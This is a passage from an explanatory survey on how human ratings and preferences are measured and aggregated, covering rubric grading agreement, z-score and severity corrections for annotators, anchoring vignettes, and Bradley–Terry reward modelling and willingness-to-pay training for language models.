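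Adding up points also assumes that a criterion is worth the same whatever else the answer contains. This assumption is often false. For example, giving the correct dose deserves points only if the answer has named the right drug.

### How well graders agree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed about 61,000 decisions by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. They said "met" 77 percent of the time, and two people who said "met" at random that often would disagree in about 35 percent of cases. The data cover 34 general criteria that HealthBench uses across many conversations, so they don't show how well physicians agree on the thousands of criteria for single conversations.

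Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in the decisions. A yes-or-no question about a specific point probably leaves less room for personal habits than a scale from 0 to 100. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent, and the remaining 81.8 percent came from the particular combination of physician, criterion and answer, or from chance. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from passing ones.

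Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. Physicians disagreed in 28 percent of cases when the conversation was unclear or lacked information, but in only about 13 percent when the medical question was open, which was no higher than for questions with no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer should admit doubt when medicine has no firm answer. Clearer questions would remove only a little of the disagreement, though, since this distinction explains about 3 percent of the variation in it.

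*ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical answers and describes their agreement as "substantial but non-uniform". The difficult cases often involved plausible answers that left something important unsaid, such as when to treat a symptom as an emergency. Graders may differ on whether to give credit for what an answer only implies.

Language models also differ in their verdicts: in *Autorubric* (2026), two models applying rubrics to research reports agreed 78.5 percent of the time. Agreement was 74.2 percent on criteria that were merely nice to have and about 81 percent on the rest. The lower agreement on minor criteria does less harm because a wrong verdict on one changes the score by few points.

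Graders can also agree on a score that is too high. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models graded answers to HealthBench questions with and without inserted false statements. No model gave the false version a lower score in most pairs, and the most common result was a tie, probably because no criterion mentioned the errors. A physician can list the mistakes she expects, but not everything that a model might make up. A score of 100 percent therefore doesn't guarantee an answer that physicians would put at the top.

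### Whether a rubric settles the disagreement

Rubrics can also miss merits that experts recognise when they see them. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers evaluate a language model's work on 30 legal tasks. For each task, the researchers used different prompts to produce three versions meant to be of low, middling and high quality. When lawyers compared two versions directly, they favoured the one intended to be better 66.9 percent of the time. Rubric scores were higher for that version 54.2 percent of the time, hardly better than chance, and rubric scoring took more than twice as long.

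As with the sizes of GPT-3, the researchers assumed the order that the methods were meant to recover. A lawyer with 30 years' experience had reviewed the ways of varying quality and found this one realistic. But if the prompts mainly changed qualities such as polish and structure, lawyers would notice the changes when comparing versions, while the versions would score similarly on a rubric about legal content. The result shows that the two methods measure different things, but it is weaker evidence that the rubrics are wrong.

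Someone also has to choose the weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes how some researchers weight all criteria equally, some ask experts and some ask a language model. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) lists HealthBench among the methods that usually weight criteria equally, which doesn't fit the range of points HealthBench uses. Equal weighting is also a choice. In the knee example, it would give X two points out of four and Y three, so Y would win, as it does with the first physician's points.

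So a rubric settles some disagreements and hides others from readers of the score. Most graders can agree on whether an answer explains the risks of surgery, but whoever assigned the points decided how much that explanation matters. This is reasonable if the score is meant to measure whether an answer meets a professional standard, since setting such standards is part of the profession's work. It is harder to defend if the score is supposed to show which answers patients prefer, because patients had no say in how the points were assigned.

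Researchers can find out how much the choice of points matters by asking several experts to assign points independently and then scoring the systems with each set. If the same system wins every time, the experts' disagreement is harmless. If the winner changes, researchers should report the scores under each set, because averaging the experts' points brings back the original question of whether ten points from one expert mean as much as ten from another.

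## Adjusting for scale use after the ratings are in

Most existing ratings were collected without anchors. A researcher who wants to average them has to estimate each annotator's offset and unit from the scores that annotator gave. Several methods can do this, and each requires an assumption about what the annotators have in common.

### Z-scores

The most common correction subtracts an annotator's mean score from each of her scores and divides the result by her standard deviation:

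z = (score − her mean) / her standard deviation.

Each annotator's scores then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a text with a z-score of 1.5 scored one and a half standard deviations above that annotator's average. WMT began standardising its scores this way in 2017.

The formula only shifts and stretches the scores, so it is another way of choosing an offset and a unit. In the earlier example, annotators A and B each preferred system X by 5 points and C preferred Y by 20, so Y had the higher raw average. Suppose A's and B's scores each have a standard deviation of 5, and C's have one of 25. In z-scores, A and B each prefer X by 1 and C prefers Y by 0.8, so X has the higher average. As with the earlier stretch, this result is right only if A and B express strong opinions within a narrow range of scores.

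MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord treat equal variance as a principle of fairness. Using it to correct for scale use requires a factual assumption that the annotators' ratings would have had the same mean and spread if they had all used the scale in the same way. This is true only if the annotators saw comparable texts and differ in their rating habits rather than in how much they care.

Researchers often justify z-scores by saying that some annotators are more generous than others. *ELQA* (2022), which deals with questions and answers about English, gives this reason. Its annotators rated five answers to each question from 1 to 5 to compare five sources of answers. If each annotator rated every source equally often, differences in generosity would cancel out without any correction. The z-scores would then affect the comparison only by dividing each annotator's ratings by their standard deviation,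 which differences in generosity don't justify.

### Annotators who saw different texts

Suppose two annotators use the scale in the same way. The first happens to get only good translations, all by systems P and Q. The second gets translations by systems X and Y.

| System | Annotator | Raw score | Her mean | Her standard deviation | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | First | 95 | 90 | 5 | +1 |
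| Q | First | 85 | 90 | 5 | −1 |
| X | Second | 70 | 50 | 20 | +1 |
| Y | Second | 30 | 50 | 20 | −1 |

The raw scores ranked the systems correctly. After the correction, X is level with P and well ahead of Q, although both annotators would have preferred Q to X. The correction also makes the 10-point gap between P and Q look as large as the 40-point gap between X and Y.

An evaluation rarely separates systems this completely, but Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, found milder versions of the problem in the competition's data from 2018 to 2020. In the older format, annotators scored single sentences in batches of about 100, and almost every batch contained all the systems. In a newer format, they still scored each sentence, but read them in order as part of a whole document translated by one system. Whole documents took up more of each batch, so many batches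 had no room for all the systems.

Knowles removed the human translations from the data, recalculated the z-scores and checked whether the remaining systems kept their order. The order changed in 4 of 21 rankings from the older format and in 18 of 25 from the newer one. In another test she kept the human translations but lowered their scores. For English to German in 2020, a system called PROMT_NMT ranked slightly below one called AFRL. When Knowles halved the human translations' scores, PROMT_NMT rose significantly above AFRL even though neither system's raw scores had changed, which is the kind of change Arrow complained about. Most of the changes were small, though, and many only swapped systems that were already close.

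Dividing by the standard deviation also gives great weight to annotators whose ratings hardly vary. If an annotator gives 80 to nineteen translations and 81 to the twentieth, the 81 is more than four standard deviations above her mean. WMT removes annotators whose standard deviation is zero, but hers is about 0.2, so that rule would not remove her.

### Do z-scores need normally distributed ratings?

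If annotators score the same texts and their scales differ only in offset and unit, z-scores remove the difference completely, whatever shape the ratings have. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object that z-scores don't necessarily make annotators comparable, because ratings aren't guaranteed to follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. The formula doesn't require one, as a small example shows. Suppose one annotator scores four texts 10, 10, 10 and 90, and another has the same opinions but uses a narrower range, scoring them 45, 45, 45 and 65. Neither set resembles a bell curve, but both become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73.

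Some other uses of z-scores do require normality. On a normal curve, a z-score of 1.73 means a text is better than about 96 percent of texts, but in the example it is only better than three texts out of four. A rule that discards scores more than three standard deviations from the mean removes about three in a thousand if the scores are normal, but may remove many more or none if they aren't. A t-test on a handful of z-scores also relies on normality. With hundreds of independent scores, normality matters much less, because averages of large samples are roughly normal even when the individual scores aren't.

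Normally distributed ratings wouldn't make z-scores safe either, because z-scores would still treat a typical difference as equally important to the lawyer and to each of her two colleagues.

A better objection, related to the one about normality, is that two people's scores for the same texts can have distributions with different shapes. For instance, one person may bunch most texts near the top of the scale while the other spreads them evenly. Their scores then differ by more than offset and unit, so shifting and stretching cannot make them agree.

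### When z-scores make rankings more stable

The benefit of z-scores depends on how researchers divide the work among raters. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 scores from professional translators who had marked errors. Three translators scored every system's version of each document. The researchers then sampled these scores to simulate many smaller evaluations. They measured stability as the probability that a second evaluation would confirm the direction of every significant difference found in the first.

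Giving all the versions of a document to the same translator helped most. For English to German, it roughly doubled stability compared with assigning versions without this rule. When the researchers also divided the work equally, z-scores added only a modest improvement. Z-scores helped much more when a few translators did most of the scoring, or when different translators scored different versions of a document. In the second case, their offsets no longer cancel, so subtracting each translator's mean removes a source of error.

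Riley and colleagues also tried multiplying each translator's penalties so that everyone had the same mean penalty. This keeps "no errors" at zero for everybody, but its effect on stability was less consistent. They only weakly recommend z-scores, because z-scores helped most in evaluations that didn't follow their other advice. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) follows them in standardising its error scores.

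A stable ranking can still be wrong. For example, ranking systems alphabetically would give the same result every time, whatever their quality. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the variation between evaluations might move the ranking away from the true one.

### Estimating how severe each annotator is

With z-scores, everything unusual about an annotator's scores counts as her habit, including the quality of the texts she happened to get. Researchers can separate the two if several people score the same texts. In the simplest model,

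score = quality of the text + leniency of the annotator + random error.

Suppose the two annotators who scored P, Q, X and Y also score one extra text, and both give it 60. They are then equally lenient, and their raw scores need no adjustment. If the second annotator gives the extra text 40, she is 20 points stricter. Adding 20 to her scores puts X at 90, between P and Q, and Y at 50. One shared text would be too few in practice, since even a professional translator who scores the same translation twice can give scores 10 points apart. With 25 shared texts, the random error in the estimated difference between the annotators is a fifth as large as with one.

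Organisations that mark examinations often use a more elaborate version, the many-facet Rasch model. The psychometrician John Michael Linacre developed it in the 1980s from the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It predicts how likely each grade is instead of predicting the score directly. For text i, annotator j and grade k,

log(P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)) = qᵢ − sⱼ − tₖ,

where q is the quality of the text, s is the severity of the annotator and t is the difficulty of the step from grade k − 1 to grade k. If the right side is 0, she is equally likely to give either grade. One more unit of severity divides the odds of the higher grade by about 2.7.

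The model gives each step its own difficulty, so unlike z-scores, it can allow for unequal steps. But the usual version assumes that all annotators have the same steps and are equally consistent. In OpenAI's summarization data, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found an annotator who was severe and also kept to the middle of the scale. A single number for severity can't describe both habits. Other versions of the model give each annotator their own steps or unit, but they need many more scores from each annotator.

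The unit of quality in this model also depends on how predictably people grade. If the annotators became more consistent, the same two texts would be further apart on the scale, even though nobody cared more about the difference between them.

### Bayesian calibration of chatbot scores

*Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov and Miller, 2018) used a severity model to compare three ways of choosing a chatbot's words. Greedy search always takes the most probable next word. Beam search keeps several unfinished replies and extends the most promising ones, and iterative beam search repeats beam search to find more varied replies. In about 200 conversations, 41 people talked to one of the three versions or to a human, then scored each conversation from 1 to 4.

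The model treats a score as a draw from a normal distribution with mean M + B and standard deviation 1, where M is the quality of the version and B is the annotator's leniency. Each B has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which pulls the estimates of leniency toward 0. If we already knew M, an annotator who scored a single conversation one point above M would get an estimated leniency of half a point. After six conversations with the same average excess, the estimate would be 6/7 of a point.

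| Partner | Raw average | Calibrated score and its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 | 2.30 ± 0.24 |
| Beam search | 2.67 | 2.70 ± 0.27 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 | 2.67 ± 0.23 |
| Human | 3.62 | 3.37 ± 0.22 |

Iterative beam search has the highest raw score among the chatbots, and beam search has the highest score after calibration. But beam search's lead is only 0.03 points, with an uncertainty about ten times as large, so calibration turned an apparent winner into a tie. Kulikov and Miller conclude that greedy search lags significantly behind, but this is less clear from the overall scores. If the errors are independent, the gap of 0.40 between greedy and beam search is only about 1.1 times its uncertainty.

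The evidence against greedy search is stronger in the annotators' marks for single exchanges. They marked 38 percent of exchanges as bad with greedy search and 35 percent with beam search. After calibration, which here also adjusts for how far into the conversation each exchange came, the figures were 54 and 27 percent. Because the correction widened the gap from 3 percentage points to 27, it needs checking, for example by testing whether the model can predict scores that the researchers held back.

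The model also uses the same unit for every annotator. If an annotator is generous to talkative chatbots and harsh to terse ones, B includes only her average generosity. On a scale that stops at 4, a lenient annotator can't show her leniency towards a partner everyone would rate 4.

### Why groups with nothing in common can't be compared

Suppose one group of annotators scores only systems P and Q, and another group scores only X and Y, on different texts. We can add 10 points to the estimated quality of everything by P and Q and subtract 10 from the estimated leniency of everyone in the first group. Every predicted score stays the same, so we can't tell from the scores which estimates are right, even if each group scores more texts from the same systems.

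A chain of shared texts is enough to compare the severity of raters who never scored the same text. In the English-to-German data of Riley and colleagues, seven translators rotated through seven sets of documents. The first translator shared no documents with the fourth, but both shared some with the second, so we can compare the first and fourth through her. Each extra link adds some random error to the comparison.

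The English-to-Chinese translators worked in two groups of three, and the groups shared no documents. If one group gave worse scores, its members may have been stricter or its documents may have been harder to translate. This uncertainty did not harm the ranking, because both groups scored all the systems. One can also use the systems to link annotators. Kulikov and Miller do this because no two of their annotators scored the same conversation. This method requires each system to be equally good, on average, in the work that each annotator saw.

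Bayesian software will still produce an estimate for groups with no link. Under a prior like Kulikov and Miller's, it attributes part of the gap to the raters and part to the systems, in proportions set by the prior. In effect, the researchers have assumed that the two groups are equally lenient on average. This assumption is justified if raters were randomly assigned to the groups, but not if the groups were recruited in different countries.

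### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can create a link on purpose by having everyone score a few extra cases. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed doing this in surveys with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. They had asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say, although only Mexico had competitive national elections. The respondents then rated the imaginary people on the same scale. Relative to their ratings of these people, the Mexicans rated their own say higher than the Chinese did.

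The simplest version of the method replaces a person's answer y with its position among her own ratings of the vignettes. With two vignettes that she rates v₁ and v₂, where v₁ is lower, there are five positions:

1. y is below v₁.
2. y equals v₁.
3. y lies between v₁ and v₂.
4. y equals v₂.
5. y is above v₂.

With J vignettes there are 2J + 1 possible positions. These are only ordered, so averaging them is again a problem because the steps between them may be unequal. King and colleagues also developed a statistical model that uses the vignettes to estimate where each person's answer categories begin and end.

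Annotators can score a shared set of reference texts in the same way. If we assume that their scales differ only in offset and unit, two references are enough to correct an annotator's score s:

corrected score = (s − v₁) / (v₂ − v₁).

This is the same as fixing the scale with a pair of outcomes that everyone ranks in the same order. The practical difference is that annotators choose their own scores for the references and don't need to know which texts are the references.

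The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for everything else. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees the same level of the rated quality in a given vignette, so any differences in its scores come only from how people use the scale.

Survey tests of the two assumptions have had mixed results. In 2011, Arthur van Soest and colleagues compared Irish students' ratings of their own drinking with the number of drinks they reported. Correcting the ratings with vignettes brought them closer to the reported number, which supports response consistency. In the same year, Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions on older people in England who had rated their own memory and mobility. They reasoned that vignette equivalence must be false if some groups see a larger difference between two vignettes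 than others do. To test response consistency, they used objective health measures to estimate how people used the scale when rating themselves. The data contradicted both assumptions, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for memory and other mental abilities.

Response consistency should be easier to satisfy in annotation, because a reference text is the same kind of thing as the other texts an annotator rates. But an annotator's use of the scale can shift while she works. Knowles suggested in 2021 that all WMT annotators score a common calibration set, but warned that they might use the scale differently in the rest of their work if it contained other kinds of text. WMT collected such sets in 2022. In *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (2024), Knowles and Lo report that annotators used the 0–100 scale very differently even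 for the same translations, and that small features of the rating form affected how they used it. In other WMT data, they found that annotators scored a repeated sentence slightly lower after seeing damaged translations of the sentences before it.

For matters of taste, vignette equivalence is the harder assumption to meet. Suppose the only reference is a competent ghost story. One reader gives it 60, and another, who dislikes ghost stories, gives it 30. Both give a comedy 70. A correction that treats the 30-point gap as strictness raises the second reader's comedy score to 100, so the comedy's average goes up because she dislikes ghost stories.

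A third reference text helps detect such cases. If one annotator scores three references 20, 50 and 80, and another gives them 40, 50 and 60, their scales may differ only in offset and unit. If the second gives them 40, 58 and 60 instead, the annotators differ in something else as well, perhaps taste. Researchers can still fix the scale with the lowest and highest references if everyone agrees on their order, but they have no reason to treat the disagreement about the middle one as an error.

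### What scores can add to rankings

All the corrections so far assume that annotators' habits follow some simple pattern. Researchers who distrust these assumptions often keep only the order of each person's scores. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that this discards information, even if the habits follow no pattern.

The basic case has two items, such as two papers submitted to a conference, and one is better than the other. Two reviewers each receive one item at random. A reviewer who sees an item worth x reports f(x), where f differs between reviewers and can be any function that always gives a better item a higher score. An opponent who wants the method to fail may even choose the two functions. Each reviewer has only one item to rank, so rankings can't show which item is better, and anyone using rankings alone can only guess, with a 50 percent chance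 of being right.

Choosing the item with the higher score is no better in the worst case. If one reviewer's lowest score is above the other's highest, this rule always picks the item that the lenient reviewer received. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule is better than guessing in every case. But a rule that includes some chance is. Let d be the gap between the two scores, and pick the item with the higher score with probability

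(1 + w(d)) / 2,

where w can be any function that rises with d and stays between 0 and 1, without reaching 1. One possibility is w(d) = d / (1 + d).

To see why this works, take the strict annotator and the lenient one who gives everything 20 points more. Item Y is worth 65 to the strict annotator and X is worth 60. If the lenient annotator gets Y, the scores are 85 and 60, and Y leads by 25. If she gets X, the scores are 80 and 65, and X leads by 15. The gap is larger when it points in the right direction. This holds for any pair of reviewers, because adding up the better item's lead over the two possible assignments leaves

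[f₁(better) − f₁(worse)] + [f₂(better) − f₂(worse)],

and both brackets are positive. A rule that trusts large gaps more than small ones is therefore right more than half the time.

The advantage can be tiny. In this example, w(d) = d / (1 + d) picks the better item 50.6 percent of the time. Using w(d) = d / (20 + d), which suits a scale of this size better, raises that to about 53 percent.

Wang and Shah extend the result to A/B tests, in which half of the reviewers score one item and the other half score the other. For any number of reviewers, choosing the item with the higher mean, the higher median or the most wins is not guaranteed to beat guessing. Pairing the reviewers, applying the random rule to each pair and taking a majority vote does beat guessing. For rankings of more than two items, their main theorem assumes that each reviewer scores a randomly chosen pair and that every true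 ranking was equally likely at the start. Under these conditions, a method that uses scores recovers the whole ranking more often than any method that uses only the order within each pair.

This protection makes the random rule less accurate than choosing the higher score when reviewers report true values. In one of their simulations with two reviewers, choosing the higher score would have made no errors when both reported true values, while the random rule made about a quarter fewer errors than guessing. When one reviewer added a constant, choosing the higher score would have been no better than guessing, while the random rule made about 9 percent fewer errors.

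This result is consistent with social choice theory, which holds that scores without a common unit are no more useful than rankings. Wang and Shah assume that the items have a true order and that all reviewers would rank them in that order, so they are recovering the order from people who report it on different scales. If A prefers X and C prefers Y, there is no true order to recover, and the theorem doesn't address whose preference should count for more.

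### Learning how people's answers are related

*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) examines when a more complicated method is worth using instead of simple averaging. The researchers asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. Everyone answered every question on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5. The researchers then merged neighbouring answers to make five-point and two-point versions.

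They used the answers of up to 20 of the people to predict how the other 19 people's answers would be distributed. The simple method counts how many people in the sample gave each answer, then moves the result part of the way towards the usual distribution over all questions. The alternative is a neural network that learns from other questions how each person's answers relate to everyone else's. If one person is usually harsher than the rest, the network can learn that her −1 often goes with positive answers from other people.

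With two-point answers, the network hardly helped: it needed about 17 people to do as well as the simple method did with 18. With five points it needed about 44 percent fewer people, and with eleven points about 54 percent fewer. Kagrecha and colleagues explain that the simple method uses only whether each answer lies above or below a given point. That is all a two-point answer contains, but a finer answer also shows how far it lies from that point, and the network can use this.

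The network needs training data, which reduces the saving. The researchers imagine scoring 10,000 items. The simple method would use 20 scores for each, or 200,000 in total. On a five-point scale, the network needs 29 percent fewer people under a measure of accuracy closer to the needs of AI training, so 14 scores per item are enough. Training it takes another 20 scores on each of 1,000 items. That makes 140,000 + 20,000 = 160,000 scores, a saving of 20 percent. The calculation assumes that the same people score every item, although the researchers suggest ways to relax this.

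The network makes better use of a small sample, but it doesn't give people a common unit. It predicts what 19 other people would answer on their own scales. If most of them were lenient, an accurate prediction would be lenient too. The study also didn't compare any systems, so it doesn't show whether using the network would have changed which one won.

### Which corrections change the winner

Two earlier examples show how much the methods' results can differ. In one, annotators A, B and C all scored both systems but disagreed about which was better. In the other, the strict and lenient annotators agreed that Y was better, but the lenient one scored eight of X's ten texts and only two of Y's.

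| Method | Winner with A, B and C | Winner with the strict and lenient annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | Y | X |
| Severity model that corrects only offsets | Y | Y |
| Z-scores, with standard deviations of 5, 5 and 25 for A, B and C | X | Y |
| Two shared reference texts | X or Y, depending on the texts | Y |

For the strict and lenient annotators, every correction removes the 20 points of leniency, so the system they both prefer wins. A, B and C all scored both systems, so there is no offset to correct. Their winner changes only if a method changes the units, and the methods differ in how they do that.

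Real evaluations contain both kinds of problem. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) had crowdworkers score translations either as text or as text with audio, and ranked the systems by raw scores and by z-scores. The two rankings differed, and they differed more when the crowdworkers also heard audio. The human translation came last in both formats, and the researchers suspect that the crowdworkers couldn't tell human translations from machine translations. If so, correcting for scale use wouldn't help, because the crowdworkers shared the error.

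Corrections can also do damage when each person has given only a few scores. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising the reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". If a reviewer scores only six papers, that is too few to tell whether her mean is low because she is strict or because the papers were weak.

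When a correction changes the winner, researchers can correct only the offsets first to see whether the offsets or the units are responsible. If the winner still changes, they can test that result by having the same annotators score the texts they missed. If the winner changes only after they correct the units too, more scores of the same kind won't show which result is right. The researchers then need to know what a point is worth to each annotator, for example by measuring how much editing time a better translation saves her.

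## Preference data for training language models

Developers of language models mostly collect pairwise comparisons, so annotators have no rating scale to use strictly or leniently. The developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to earn a high average reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the rewards are averaged, it matters again how large one point is.

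### The unit in the Bradley–Terry formula

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(X) and r(Y) are the rewards of two answers, an annotator picks X with probability

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(X) − r(Y)))).

Solving for the gap between the rewards gives

r(X) − r(Y) = log(P / (1 − P)).

If an annotator picks answer X over answer Y 73 percent of the time, the gap between their rewards is 1. If she picks X 95 percent of the time, the gap is about 2.9. The unit of reward is therefore defined by how consistently people choose the better answer.

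The annotator who picks X 95 percent of the time may care almost three times as much as the one who picks it 73 percent of the time, or she may care just as much and read more carefully. The same ambiguity arose with choices between gambles.

The offset is less of a problem. The formula contains only differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt, so we can add any number to all the rewards for one prompt, and a different number for the next, without changing the result. When developers compare two language models on the same prompts, these numbers cancel.

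### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

A single reward model usually learns from many annotators' choices, without data on who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, or average win rate against the other answers. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

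The best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. An answer's predicted wins rise with its reward, so an answer that wins more often overall must have a higher reward.

If every annotator always picks the answer she prefers, the Borda count is also an average of scores, where each annotator scores an answer by the percentage of the other answers she likes less. Her favourite gets 100 percent and her least favourite gets 0, so pooling comparisons fixes everyone's offset and unit. Every step in an annotator's ranking is equally large, however much she cares about the difference.

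Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Its developer asks users which answers they prefer, and most users come from richer families. They have little interest in the Pell Grant, which helps students from poorer families pay for college. In the following table, the utilities are invented and share a unit:

| Answer | Eight richer students, each | Two poorer students, each | Average |
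|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the grant | 50 | 90 | 58 |
| Gives more advice on essays | 55 | 20 | 48 |

The answer about the grant has the higher average by 10 points. But eight students out of ten pick the essay advice, so its reward is higher by log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4. The comparisons don't show that, with the grant answer instead of the essay advice, the richer students would lose 5 points and the poorer ones would gain 70. A reward model trained on honest ratings in a common unit would rank the answers correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn of the opposite danger, that a system that follows the strongest preferences may serve a few extreme people.

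The Borda count is also open to Arrow's objection about irrelevant options. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that it handles near-copies poorly, and these are common among a chatbot's answers. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer X to Y, so X has the higher reward. Now add a copy of Y with an obvious spelling mistake, which everyone ranks just below Y. X beats both in 60 percent of comparisons. Y beats X in 40 percent and its copy in 100 percent, an average of 70 percent, so Y now has the higher reward. This can happen even if X has the higher average utility. If annotators couldn't tell Y from its copy and picked between them at random, Y would average only 45 percent and X would stay ahead.

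Pooling does no harm when annotators disagree in much the same way about every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward then ranks answers by average utility, if people's deviations from the average are independent from one answer to the next and not too unusual. The deviations in the grant example aren't independent, because the students who like one answer most like the other least. For the general case, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, however many there are.

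Developers can look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators had picked the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the less harmful one in the other. Differences between the answers' average rewards accounted for 89 percent of the variation in reward when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone, 77 percent with the harmlessness data alone, and 53 percent with both. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the two sets of judgments conflict.

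The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer in 25 percent of cases. One version of the new model did so in 32 percent of cases when they used its average reward, but in only 13 percent when they used a very pessimistic estimate, the 1st percentile of the reward distribution. Learning a distribution therefore helped only when they also used the pessimistic estimate. The method doesn't supply a common unit either. In the version that estimates a mean and a spread, multiplying all the means and spreads by ten leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

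### Trade-offs between prompts

Comparisons also lose information when only one person's preferences count. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two language models that differ on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B is slightly better on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons even though A is much the better model.

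Someone who never asks medical questions might make the same three choices and prefer B. A training method that uses only the choices must select the same model for both people, so it selects the wrong model for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum use this argument to prove that no method based on comparisons alone can always find the best available model.

Their proof treats each choice as a plain yes or no. The Bradley–Terry formula also infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose one answer over the other. But nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The formula therefore gives both pairs a large reward gap, although the medical difference matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers, which is too little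 to estimate a frequency.

### Asking what a better answer is worth

As an alternative, Whitfill and Slocum ask about willingness to pay. The annotator picks the better answer, then states the most she would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Nobody actually pays, but they rely on earlier research that found no large difference between stated and real payments.

Training then aims to make the gap between two rewards equal to the stated amount w, by minimising

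(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

over all the pairs. In their experiments, they adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Five annotators provided more than 25,000 amounts for pairs of chatbot answers. They reported that stating an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing an answer. For a prompt about common data structures, a pair consisting of a proper explanation and a spreadsheet error message got 6.34. A pair of acceptable definitions of "nuclear family", one more formal and informative, got 0.13.

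The amounts contain information that the choices lack. On pairs held back from training, the method that used amounts predicted the amounts with a squared error 56 percent lower than ordinary DPO. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts cluster more tightly than the Bradley–Terry formula implies. That argument is weaker, because the formula describes how choices vary for a single pair and allows any spread of strengths across pairs.

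The table gives the results with human data. The first two rows come from a small test in which two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say directly which model they preferred.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model the annotator prefers (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the two methods disagree (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
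| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of test prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The small test is the strongest evidence because it compares each method's choice with a preference between whole models. The percentages in its second row add up to more than 100 because either choice counts as correct if the annotator is indifferent. With full training, the model was hardly better at ranking the preferred answer higher, but it did better on the pairs that annotators valued most and worse on style, as one would hope if the amounts are right. The size of the gain is uncertain. On the measure weighted by amount, it ranged from 4 to 28 percentage points, depending on how far training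 could move the model from its starting point. On Arena-Hard, the improvement is about two more wins per hundred, and the paper gives no margin of error.

In a simulation that used an existing reward model in place of human annotators, training on the exact gaps between its rewards produced a 50 percent higher average reward than training on its choices. This shows how much perfect information about preference strength could help, but people's reports of how strongly they prefer something are far from perfect.

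### Is a dollar worth the same to everyone?

Money, which Boutilier also suggested as a common unit, gives all annotators the same measure, unlike a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Whitfill and Slocum assume that every extra dollar adds the same amount to a person's utility. This is reasonable for one person and small sums, but it doesn't imply that a dollar is worth the same to two different people.

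Suppose a rich annotator would pay 10 dollars to get answer X instead of Y, and two poorer annotators would each pay 2 dollars to get Y instead of X. In dollars, X wins by 10 to 4. If a dollar matters ten times as much to each of the poorer annotators, the rich annotator's 10 dollars are worth only as much as 1 of their dollars, and Y wins by 4 to 1.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to account for differences between annotators. If the rich annotator would pay ten times as much as the others for every improvement, this cancels the effect of her wealth. It also cancels any real difference in stakes, as with the lawyer and her colleagues. After the division, the annotators' amounts have equal variance but no longer share the dollar as a unit.

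They justify the division on the grounds that a reward function can be multiplied by any positive constant. That holds for one person's rewards, but using different constants for different annotators can change which answer has the higher pooled average, as happened with annotators A, B and C.

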